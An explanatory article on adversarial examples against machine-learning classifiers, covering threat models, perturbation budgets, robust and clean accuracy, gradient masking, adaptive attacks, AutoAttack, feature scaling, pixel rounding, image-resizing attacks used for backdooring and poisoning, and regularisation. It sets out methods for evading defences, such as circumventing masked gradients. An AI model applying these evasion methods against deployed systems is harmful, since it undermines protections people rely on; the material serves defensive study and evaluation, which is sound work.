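# Defences against adversarial examples and what they cost in accuracy

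## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence scored?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, uses the usual illustration, a photograph of a panda. Adding a small, carefully calculated pattern to the photograph makes the classifier report a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still recognises a panda. Engineers can harden a classifier against such attacks by changing its inputs or its training. Hardened classifiers often make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so anyone choosing a defence has to know what it protects against and how many extra mistakes it causes.

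A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels; for a loan application, they might be income, existing debt and years in the current job. The classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on examples with known labels. Engineers do this by computing the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes slightly, and moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can leave the weights unchanged, compute the gradient for the input features instead, and change those features to raise the loss.

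By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters, and for years afterwards many researchers hoped that more complex, non-linear classifiers would resist such tricks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to evade such classifiers, including neural networks that detected malicious PDF files. In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and made one for every image and network they tried. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation and a one-step attack that needs little computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its many-step successor, projected gradient descent (PGD), later became the standard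 attack and the basis of adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples made against its current state. Most other defences of the period were later broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, and broke six completely and a seventh in part.

### What the attacker may do

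The field has no agreed definition of "adversarial example". In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a broad one: any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. His own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts under this definition. The narrower definition, which limits how much the input can be changed, is easier to use for measurement. A test needs the right answer for every altered input, and paying people to label each one is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, the altered picture keeps the original's label.

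Take an input x with correct label y, and a set Δ of permitted changes. A change δ in Δ is a successful attack if the classifier's top label for x + δ is not y. The threat model specifies what the attacker knows, which inputs he can change and by how much.

The main distinction in attackers' knowledge is between white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its weights, and black-box attackers, who know less. How much less varies from paper to paper, and Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently. Only some black-box attackers can send the model inputs and read its answers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists this query access as a separate capability from control over the test data.

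Keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. An attacker can build a substitute model, attack that, and send the results to the real target. In the first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues tested six classifiers of handwritten digits and found that examples made for one fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time. Attackers can improve their odds by building examples against several models at once. In 2016 results reproduced by Goodfellow, researchers did this with four image networks, and a fifth network classified at most 6% of the examples correctly. The changes to the images were fairly large, around 17 brightness levels out of 255.

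The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows. Interpreting it requires a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a unit. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows the attacker to make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

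Image researchers mostly use ℓ∞, and Goodfellow illustrates a good reason for this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Leaving out the 1s, which are easy to confuse with 7s, the closest two digits with different labels in his ℓ2 comparison are a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel leaves a 4 legible but has an ℓ2 size of 4.8. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn the 4 into a real 9. Under ℓ∞, the noise has a size of 0.3 and changing the digit takes at least 0.76, so a budget of 0.3 allows the noise but not a change of digit.

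None of this carries over neatly to a loan application, because a single ε across all its fields would not describe what a real applicant can change. In an image, every pixel can change slightly and independently of the rest. A loan applicant can ask for a smaller sum, describe the purpose differently or move savings into the account the bank will check, but he cannot change his date of birth or delete a missed payment from his credit file. Some fields take only whole numbers or categories, and others are linked, so that a change in declared debt also changes the debt-to-income ratio. Biggio and colleagues met the same difficulty with PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and where each addition may change several features at once. They wrote such limits into the attack itself, for instance by letting a feature increase but never decrease, and chose a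 distance that reflects the attacker's effort.

Even for images, the fixed budget is a simplification. Goodfellow calls it a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but not a model of real-world security. A real attacker may instead rotate the picture or stick tape on a road sign.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, set out what an ℓ∞ attacker can do to it. After a change δ the score is

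w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

Feature i contributes wᵢδᵢ to the shift. Since δᵢ lies between −ε and +ε, that contribution is at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker gets the maximum by moving the feature the full distance ε in the direction of the weight's sign. He can do this for every feature at once, so the largest possible shift is

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute weights. Reversing all the signs pushes the score down by the same amount. If the weights have average size m, the shift equals ε·m·n. The budget ε stays the same however many features there are, while the shift grows with n.

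Take a digit image with 784 pixels, suppose that every weight has size 0.05, and let ε be 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. Each pixel moves the score by only 0.005. Together they move it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. In logistic regression, a linear model that converts the score into a probability, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in the right label. Subtract 3.92 and the confidence is 13%. (If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, a black pixel cannot get any darker, and the attacker achieves somewhat less.)

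Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, here 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the worst case. The factor of 28 is the square root of 784, the number of pixels, so the gap between random and worst-case changes widens as inputs get larger. In a test by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while calculated changes about one sixteenth that size left none.

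Goodfellow and colleagues tried the linear attack on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A perturbation of that size is visible, but people read the altered digits easily.

The formula is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. The success of FGSM supported this argument, because the attack treats the network as if it were linear around the input. With ε = 0.1, it raised one network's error to 87% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against the argument. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear pieces of the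 network's function, and that the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. FGSM still works on deep networks, but the explanation for why it works is much less secure there than for linear models.

### Two accuracies and a baseline

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack alters them within the budget. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the attack then causes it to misclassify 350 of those. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%. An image that the model misclassifies before the attack counts as an error in both measures, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

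Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can each mislead when reported alone. No attack can change the answer of a model that labels every picture "cat", but the model is useless. On ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. One of Szegedy and colleagues' small digit networks classified more than 98% of clean test digits correctly but none of the altered ones.

The clean accuracy lost to a defence is the clean accuracy of a standard model, trained only on unaltered data and with no defence, minus that of its hardened counterpart. The gap between the hardened model's own clean and robust accuracy shows how much damage the attack does, not how much accuracy the defence loses. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that papers on robustness almost always leave out the standard model. A reader who learns that a hardened model has 84% clean accuracy therefore cannot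 tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. Bunzel argues that losing two points may be acceptable in exchange for protection, while losing ten may make the model unusable.

The measured accuracy loss from a defence depends on which standard model is used for comparison. A standard model with the same architecture (the same arrangement and number of layers) isolates the effect of the defence. The best standard model on the market shows a buyer how much accuracy he is giving up, but part of that gap comes from its better architecture. An accuracy loss can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline, just as a perturbation budget can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

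Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, because an exact figure requires checking every permitted change to every test image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this is computationally intractable in general, even for very small networks. In practice, testers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. That count includes any images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it, so the published figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead, but for models not trained with certification in mind, that bound is often far below the true figure.

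### Testing a defence with the right attack

How well a defence scores depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who can train on attacks fixed in advance usually wins, but in real use the defender deploys a model first and the attacker then has time to study it. A fair test therefore uses adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its author has to show that no attack can succeed.

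Many early defences passed their tests through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to the attacker without correcting the classifier's errors. In a thought experiment by Goodfellow and Papernot, a classifier reports only its top label, "airplane", instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image now produces no change in the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats as before. The attacker trains a substitute model that does report probabilities, finds adversarial examples for it, and uses them to attack the original.

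Masking can also happen by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it brings its confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

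Seven of the nine ICLR defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of masking and found a way around each. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image, the attacker runs the step as normal but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If it passes the input through a long internal loop that makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

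They also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these signs should appear if the attack is working properly. Researchers began to treat any defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the signs do not cover every case of masking and are not conclusive.

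Adaptive testing spread from almost no defence papers in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but it did not reliably expose weak defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from leading conferences, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Under attack, most were no more accurate than an undefended model. The attacks needed no new techniques. Researchers had often tested their own defence with an attack that had broken a different one, without redesigning it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own.

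AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published a month later, is an automatic test that they proposed only as a minimum for any new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken the test of their own defence by tuning it badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are multiplied by a positive constant. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times per image and uses no gradients, which is a safeguard against gradient masking. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than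 the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened the same year, applies AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the much larger photographs of ImageNet. The organisers run the evaluation themselves. They exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. This keeps the ranking meaningful but leaves the excluded kinds of defence without a score. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to attack the listed models and publish the lowest accuracy reached. For the top three CIFAR-10 models on an early version of the board, the extra attacks lowered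 AutoAttack's figure by less than a tenth of a point. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is hard to beat on conventional, adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for the excluded models.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from top venues that adaptive attacks have bypassed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that evaluations of the attacks themselves often have methodological flaws, and proposes a common protocol, AttackBench, for finding the attack implementations that come closest to a model's true worst case. Progress has been slow even on small perturbations, according to *Position* (2025), which attributes this partly to evaluations that lacked rigour.

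## Does scaling the input features protect a classifier?

Feature scaling, which converts the columns of a dataset to a common range or spread before they enter the model, does not by itself protect a classifier from attack. Engineers routinely scale features, usually to make training easier. But scaling changes what the model learns and how much a given perturbation budget lets an attacker change each original feature, so the same model can look safe or fragile depending on the scale chosen.

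The two common methods both subtract one number from every value in a column and divide by another:

x′ = (x − c) / s.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, list the usual choices of c and s. Min-max scaling uses the column's smallest value and its range:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

The training values then run from 0 to 1. Standardisation uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean:

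x′ = (x − μ) / σ.

Standardising a column gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Min-max scaling is more sensitive to extreme values. For example, one millionaire in a file of loan applicants pushes everyone else towards the bottom of the scaled income range.

Anyone who knows c and s can undo either method with x = s·x′ + c, so neither discards any information.

### Rescaling a finished model

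Suppose a bank approves loans when the following score exceeds a threshold:

0.00002 · income + 0.02 · age.

To use this classifier on scaled data, the bank multiplies each weight by that column's s and adjusts the threshold for the subtracted constants. Every applicant then gets the same decision as before, and one who overstates his income by $1,000 still gains 0.02 points. The rescaled model is therefore exactly as vulnerable as the original to an attacker whose changes are measured in dollars and years.

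A tester who keeps the same ε will nevertheless get very different results. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and scaling has changed the weights. With ε = 0.1:

| Units | Weight of income | Weight of age | What ε = 0.1 allows | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 10 cents and 5 weeks | 0.002 |
| Standardised (spreads 20,000 and 12) | 0.4 | 0.24 | $2,000 and 1.2 years | 0.064 |
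| Min-max (ranges 1,000,000 and 80) | 20 | 1.6 | $100,000 and 8 years | 2.16 |

The classifier is the same under each scaling, but the largest shift is about a thousand times the smallest. If an applicant is 0.05 points short of approval, no attack within the budget gets him the loan in raw units. After standardisation, one does, although 0.024 of its 0.064 points come from age, which he cannot change. The scaling also affects which feature appears most vulnerable. Age supplies nearly all of the shift in raw units, while income supplies 93% of it after min-max scaling.

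Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the same effect in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. If the prediction for an unaltered input is wrong by e, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget δ can raise the squared error to

(|e| + δ‖β‖₁)²,

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Now divide every input by some number η and multiply every weight by η. The predictions and the ordinary error stay the same, but ‖β‖₁ is η times larger, and so the worst-case error changes. Ribeiro and Schön prove the corresponding rule for ℓ2 attacks: a budget of δ against the rescaled model has exactly the same effect as a budget of ηδ against the original.

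Scaling the input features can change how model size and training data appear to affect robustness. When a linear model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm. For features with unit variance, that norm shrinks as the number of features m grows, which suggests that bigger models resist ℓ2 attacks better. But some researchers divide the inputs by √m to keep their typical length constant. The norm then levels off as m grows, and it increases with the number of training examples, so more data appears to make the model more vulnerable to attacks of a fixed size.

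### Choosing a budget for mixed columns

Using a single ε for every column of a table makes little sense in raw units, since a tenth of a dollar isn't comparable to a tenth of a year. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack on tabular neural networks, uses ℓ∞ distance on standardised features, on the grounds that columns with different ranges take different amounts of effort to change. This is an improvement, but a standard deviation measures how much a feature varies between people, which is only loosely related to how hard it is for one person to falsify it.

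Yes/no columns are harder to handle. After min-max scaling, changing a 0 to a 1 has size 1. After standardisation, it has size 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of ones in the column. This is 2 if half the applicants answer yes and about 10 if one in a hundred does. A budget of 0.1 therefore rules out every such change, while a budget of about 10, enough to flip the rare answer, would also let the applicant above add $200,000 to his income. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which an attack that uses one norm for both numbers and categories must either leave the categories almost unchanged or make disproportionately large changes.

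Benchmarks do not yet use a common budget either. For each model and dataset, *TabAttackBench* (2025) looks for the ε at which an attack's success rate stops rising. These values vary so much that the benchmark uses the most frequent one for each attack, which is 0.3 for both FGSM and PGD. Without the scaling method and the value of s for each column, a reader cannot tell what changes a real applicant could make within such a budget.

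### What scaling changes in training

Everything so far concerns a model whose weights are already fixed. Scaling the data before training may produce a different model.

One reason to scale features is to help the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Incomes are large numbers, so with raw data the gradient for the income weight is very large, and a step small enough to keep that weight stable barely moves the weight for age. The condition number measures this imbalance as the ratio of the data matrix's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. In tests on network traffic, *Numerically Stabilized Regularized Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that standardisation cut the condition number from 7.9 million to 1.3 on one dataset, but detection did not improve to match. On a dataset of encrypted web look-ups, standardisation lowered the share of harmless traffic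 flagged from 44% to 30%, but it also lowered the F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.90 to 0.87.

The other reason is that many training methods penalise large weights, and the size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. Larsson and Wallin fitted one such method, the lasso, to the same data twice, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On a dataset about chemical compounds, the five features with the largest weights after standardisation all had zero weight under the other scaling.

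Scaling the input features can change a classifier's weights and therefore its vulnerabilities, but it doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a neural network, is a well-documented example of rescaling that increases vulnerability. During training, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values over the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Networks usually train faster with it and end up more accurate. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found that it also reduced robustness to small adversarial changes and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets.

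Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, compared nine pairings of network and dataset with and without batch normalisation, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in all nine. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 92.2% to 95.6%, while robust accuracy against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 fell from 29.2% to 9.2%. Three related methods, which average over other groups of values, lowered robust accuracy in all seven pairings tested and also lowered clean accuracy in several of them.

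The rescaling step is harmless at test time, because batch normalisation then uses fixed means and spreads, which an engineer can fold into the neighbouring weights without changing any answers. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from what the network learned while training with it. Benz and colleagues argue that the network came to rely more on patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can destroy. Batch normalisation had limited influence when the network was trained adversarially.

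For tabular models, there appears to be no controlled test from 2025 or 2026 that varies input scaling alone and then attacks the result. The network-traffic study just described varied scaling alone but ran no attacks. The closest experiment with attacks is in Sirait and Triwinarko's *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, which trained two classifiers built from many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, to detect malicious traffic. One version of the data gave each category its own 0/1 column and scaled nothing. The other numbered the categories and standardised all the columns. A genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and mutates its most promising attempts, never fooled the random forest in the unscaled version but fooled it 99.9% of the time in the standardised one. The attack fooled XGBoost every time in both versions.

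Scaling is unlikely to have weakened the random forest itself. A decision tree only compares each feature with a cut-off, and rescaling the feature rescales the cut-off too. The new encoding of the categories may have made the difference, or the perturbation budget, or both. An ε of 0.1 meant a tenth of a raw unit in one version and a tenth of a standard deviation in the other.

Scaling helps to train a model on columns with very different units, and it lets a single perturbation budget, ε, treat those columns comparably. An engineer who uses it should convert ε back into the original units, such as dollars and years, before deciding whether the attack is realistic, and should not count the scaling as a defence.

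### Rounding the inputs

Rounding, unlike scaling, discards information. Once the pixel values 0.1 and 0.3 have both become 0, nothing later in the system can tell them apart, and an attacker who changes one into the other has achieved nothing. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) turned this into a defence. One of its methods reduces the number of colour levels in an image, so that the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to choose from. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and k equally spaced levels, the formula is

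x′ = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With k = 2 this is binarisation: values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1.

Rounding erases some changes and magnifies others. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, binarisation returns it to 0. If the attacker raises one from 0.45 to 0.55, binarisation turns a change of 0.1 into 1. Suppose that pixel values are spread evenly and the image has eight levels, 0.143 apart. With the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the attacker can push 22% of the pixels up a whole level. The average rise is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding would therefore not protect a linear model on average. It can only help if most pixel values lie well away from the rounding boundaries.

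The handwritten digits of MNIST meet that condition. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) counted about 82% of MNIST pixels near 0 and 8% near 1. They trained a network on binarised digits and attacked it with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which cannot push a fully black or white pixel across the boundary at 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 74.64%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.93%. Training took minutes. At a budget of 0.35, the binarised network's accuracy was 64%, compared with 35% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3.

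Adversarial training can also teach a network to threshold its inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that this happened in the first layer of an MNIST network. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adding thresholds by hand greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness, but suggests that this would help mainly on data that are already almost binary.

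### How rounding held up

The first results for feature squeezing came from attacks that were not adapted to it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) then attacked binarised MNIST with knowledge of the defence and succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.86. This is weaker evidence against the defence than it sounds, because a smaller change can turn a 4 into a real 9, as Goodfellow's comparison of digits showed. *Feature Squeezing* similarly objects that a success rate is not a useful measure of robustness when the attacker may change any pixel by any amount.

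Tests with a fixed budget are more informative. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used Athalye and colleagues' smooth approximation to get around the rounding step, and binarised MNIST networks still kept between 75% and 81% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, combined many attacks, including some that use no gradients, and lowered the figure to 64%, so most of the protection against ℓ∞ attacks was real.

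The protection did not extend to other attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, Schott and colleagues reduced the binarised network's accuracy to 3%, below the 8% of an undefended network. Raising a black pixel to 0.5 makes it fully white after binarisation, and an attacker with this budget can do that to nine pixels, because √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5.

Binarisation can also make a model ignore changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered digits so that people read a different number but the binarised image did not change. The model still gave the old label, now wrong, with high confidence.

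On other images, rounding did much worse. For Fashion-MNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, Chen and colleagues got 41% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs they used a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, and retrained the network for each number of levels:

| Levels per colour | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost (points) | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
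|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | – | 4.20% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 0.20 | 6.10% |
| 16 | 94.22% | 0.79 | 13.84% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 2.74 | 28.13% |
| 2 | 80.38% | 14.63 | 46.44% |

Even the two-level version, which misclassifies a fifth of ordinary photographs, fails on more than half under this mild attack. Rounding added at most 1.7 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 to a network that had already been adversarially trained. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the levels to suit each dataset, with little more success. They explain that accuracy requires many levels close together, whereas robustness requires a few levels far apart. A classifier can have both only when pixel values form well-separated clusters, as they do in MNIST.

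Other forms of rounding had similar problems. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at a budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over a standard model. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. *Feature Squeezing* also proposed a detector that combined several squeezing methods. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

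In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) blur each image, then choose colour levels specifically for it. In their adaptive tests, this helped on datasets where fixed levels had failed. Their own tests are not strong evidence, though, because Tramèr and colleagues later overturned many such evaluations.

Sirait and Triwinarko applied feature squeezing to tabular inputs that their genetic attack had altered. It restored the right answer in 29% of cases for XGBoost with unscaled data. With standardised data, it recovered 3 points for the random forest and less than half a point for XGBoost. These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attack was not designed to withstand the rounding in feature squeezing.

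### Attacks on image resizing

Image classifiers usually need pictures of a fixed size, so the system shrinks each photograph before classifying it. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how an attacker can exploit this step by slightly modifying a picture so that it looks the same at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk. The attack works because some resizing methods use only a small part of the original. A method that keeps only every tenth pixel in each direction ignores 99% of the image, so the attacker needs to change only the remaining 1%.

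*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack works with any classifier and requires no access to it. Hardening the classifier does not help, since it may be correctly labelling the image it receives. Engineers have to secure the resizing step instead, for example with a method that averages over all the pixels. They can also check for tampering by shrinking the image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. The two will not match if someone has hidden a second image in the original.

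## How much protection does regularisation give?

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to keep a model simple or smooth. It protects a classifier when it limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. The most common penalties limit the size of the weights, which protects linear models but not deep networks. Penalising the output's sensitivity to the input does protect deep networks, though usually less than adversarial training does.

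Oberman (2019), in *Partial Differential Equation Regularization for Supervised Machine Learning*, gives the general form. Training minimises

average loss + λR,

where R measures the unwanted property and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers usually add R to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. An L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. It produces the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

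### Weight penalties in linear models

In linear regression, defending against attack amounts to penalising weights. Suppose the model predicts w·x when the right answer is y, so that its error is e = y − w·x. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the error to e − w·δ. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, he can give w·δ any value from −ε‖w‖₁ to +ε‖w‖₁, and he picks the end that pushes the error further from zero. The worst squared error is therefore the one in Ribeiro and Schön's analysis of scaling:

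(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

Adversarial training minimises the average of this quantity over the training examples. Multiplied out, it becomes

e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁².

The e² is the ordinary squared error, and everything after it grows with the weights. Training against the attack therefore penalises large weights, even without an explicit penalty term. The derivation is the same for an ℓ2 attacker, with the ℓ2 norm of the weights in place of ‖w‖₁.

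The middle term looks like the lasso's penalty, except that its strength depends on the model's errors. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows when this difference disappears. The match is exact when every feature has a mean of zero, every answer y is positive, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its answer. All the errors are then positive and average out to the mean of y, whatever the weights are, so the strength of the penalty is constant. ℓ∞ adversarial training therefore has the same solution as the lasso for some λ, although no simple formula converts ε into λ. Similar reasoning connects ℓ2 adversarial training with ridge regression. If the features are merely spread symmetrically around zero, the solutions match approximately.

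Ribeiro and colleagues also consider models with more features than training examples. They prove that for every ε up to a threshold, adversarial training selects the weights with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. The norm is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks. The lasso and ridge regression, respectively, only approach these solutions as λ shrinks to zero.

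A single training example shows where the threshold comes from. Let y = 1, let x have length 1, and let the weights be w = a·x, so that the prediction is a. Under an ℓ2 attack the worst error is

|1 − a| + ε|a|.

Raising *a* from 0 to 1 removes one unit of ordinary error and adds ε units of exposure to the attacker. If ε is below 1, the best choice is *a* = 1, which fits the example perfectly. If ε is above 1, the best choice is *a* = 0, and the model ignores its input.

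The same collapse happens on real data. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) predicted the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. As they raised the ℓ2 budget, all ten weights dropped to zero at about 0.3, whereas ridge regression shrank them gradually. A model with zero weights is robust but useless, because it makes the same prediction for every patient.

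For classifiers, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues show that the attack acts inside the loss. The label y is +1 or −1, so y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. The attacker lowers this number by ε‖w‖₁ before the loss is computed. With the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x), 0), an example far enough on the correct side has zero loss even after the attack. Adversarial training then does not change the weights, whereas a separate weight penalty would keep shrinking them.

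Another equivalence holds for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and a weight penalty. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) consider an adversary who can move the training examples by a total of at most c. They prove that minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is the same as minimising the ordinary total plus c‖w‖. The proof requires data that no straight boundary can separate, so some example is always on the wrong side. The adversary can then do the most damage by moving only that example, by the full c, which raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖.

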